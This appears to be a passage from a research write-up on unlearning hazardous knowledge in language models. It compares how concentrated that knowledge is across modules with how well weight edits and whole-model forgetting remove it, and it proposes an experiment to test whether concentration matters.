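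Hazardous knowledge seems partly concentrated in a minority of modules. In Qwen3-8B, Das and Roy found that the most important 20% of modules accounted for about 58% of the total effect on hazardous questions. The next 20% added about 21%, and the last 60% accounted for the remaining 21%.

Because of that long tail, removing the capability completely also harms general performance. When Das and Roy changed up to 1% of the weights, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell to 41.2% and the model kept 96.1% of its general performance. Raising the limit to 5% lowered accuracy by only another 2.4 points, but the model kept only 91.8% of its general performance.

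Their three models offer a rough test of whether concentration helps. The last two columns give the share of above-chance WMDP accuracy that each model retained:

| Model | Effect from the top 20% of modules | Retained after Das and Roy's edit | Retained after training the whole model to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58% | 37% | 40% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 51% | 44% | 45% |
| Phi-4-mini | 47% | 50% | 51% |

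The edit removed more of the knowledge in models where it was more concentrated. But three models would fall into this order by chance one time in six. The pattern is also the same for the method that doesn't involve locating the knowledge, so concentration may not be the cause. The models also differ in size and in how much of the knowledge they had before the edit, which could explain the pattern instead.

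Shilov and colleagues provide better evidence, because they trained their model to concentrate biology knowledge in a few reserved weights. The rest of the model learned to work without those weights, so deleting them did little harm to other capabilities, and the model was slow to relearn biology. In a normally trained model, weights with a single use may be hard to find. For instance, when Merullo and colleagues deleted weights used for few texts, the model lost arithmetic along with its memorized passages.

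Distillation and data filtering, the other methods that resisted relearning well, don't depend on where a capability is. Lasting removal therefore doesn't require a bottleneck, and deleting one at run time isn't enough to achieve it. A bottleneck in the activations shows where the model uses a capability, but the weights that produce it may be spread over many layers.

Researchers could measure how much concentration matters by training several copies of a small model on the same text. Some copies would reserve 1%, 5% or 20% of each layer for one subject, and others would reserve nothing. Researchers could then apply Das and Roy's edit to every copy, adjusting its strength so that performance on the subject falls by the same amount in each, and compare the side effects and the speed of relearning. If concentration helps, the copies with 1% reserved should lose the least general ability and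 take the longest to relearn the subject.
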